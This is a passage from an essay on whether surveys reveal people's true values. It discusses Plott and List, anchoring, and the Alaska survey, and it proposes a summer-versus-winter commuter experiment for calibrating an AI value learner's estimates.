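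The economist Charles Plott (1996) thinks instead that people do have consistent preferences, and discover them through practice and feedback. List (2003) found some support for this among traders of sports cards. Inexperienced traders were reluctant to swap something they had just been given, while experienced ones were not. But a commuter can't learn through practice how much she values avoiding a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, because she gets no feedback if she survives and can't choose again if she dies.

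Defenders of surveys also point out that answers can be stable. When Carson and colleagues repeated the Alaska survey two years later with new respondents, they got nearly the same result. This is evidence against random answering, but people could produce the same stability by constructing their answers from the same wording in the same way, so it doesn't settle whether the answers match what people value.

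Most plausibly, people already have some of the value and form the rest. A commuter who has never heard of the 10-minute service already wants to stay alive, and she can work out that a dangerous service threatens her life. But she probably has to invent a dollar value for a 1 in 10,000 risk. If so, her answers are better evidence of what matters to her than of how much it matters.

A learner that chooses its own questions has some influence over the values it is trying to learn. If it first asks a commuter whether she would pay \$5 for a safer seat, she may settle on a lower amount than if it first asks about \$500. The learner could vary the opening figure between commuters and treat the resulting spread in their answers as part of its uncertainty.

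### Asking in summer and watching in winter

The icy winter would allow a direct test. In summer, researchers could ask a random half of the commuters how they would travel if ice tripled the train's risk of death. They would start with a low figure for some of these commuters and a high figure for the rest, and ask the other half nothing. When the ice came, they would compare everyone's journeys with the answers.

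A twofold exaggeration would be easy to detect. A commuter who values avoiding death at \$10 million takes the train on half of winter days. If she had said \$20 million, the learner would expect her to take it on only 12% of them. If most people exaggerated by a similar factor, the learner could divide their answers by that factor. If the factor varied unpredictably, individual answers would be of little use, though the average might still help.

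The opening figures would help to show whether the questions had formed people's values. Suppose people who heard the high figure gave higher answers in summer but travelled like everyone else in winter. The figure would then have changed their answers but not their values. If they also avoided the icy train more often, the question would have changed how they weighed the risk. Comparing commuters who were asked with those who weren't would show whether being asked had any effect.

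Researchers would then have to repeat the test with less familiar values, using binding votes or real payments where possible. If the gap between answers and behaviour grew steadily as the values became less familiar, they could cautiously extend the correction to things nobody should test, such as breathable air. If the gap varied unpredictably, a learner should treat the answers as a sign that people care about breathable air, and use other evidence to estimate how much.
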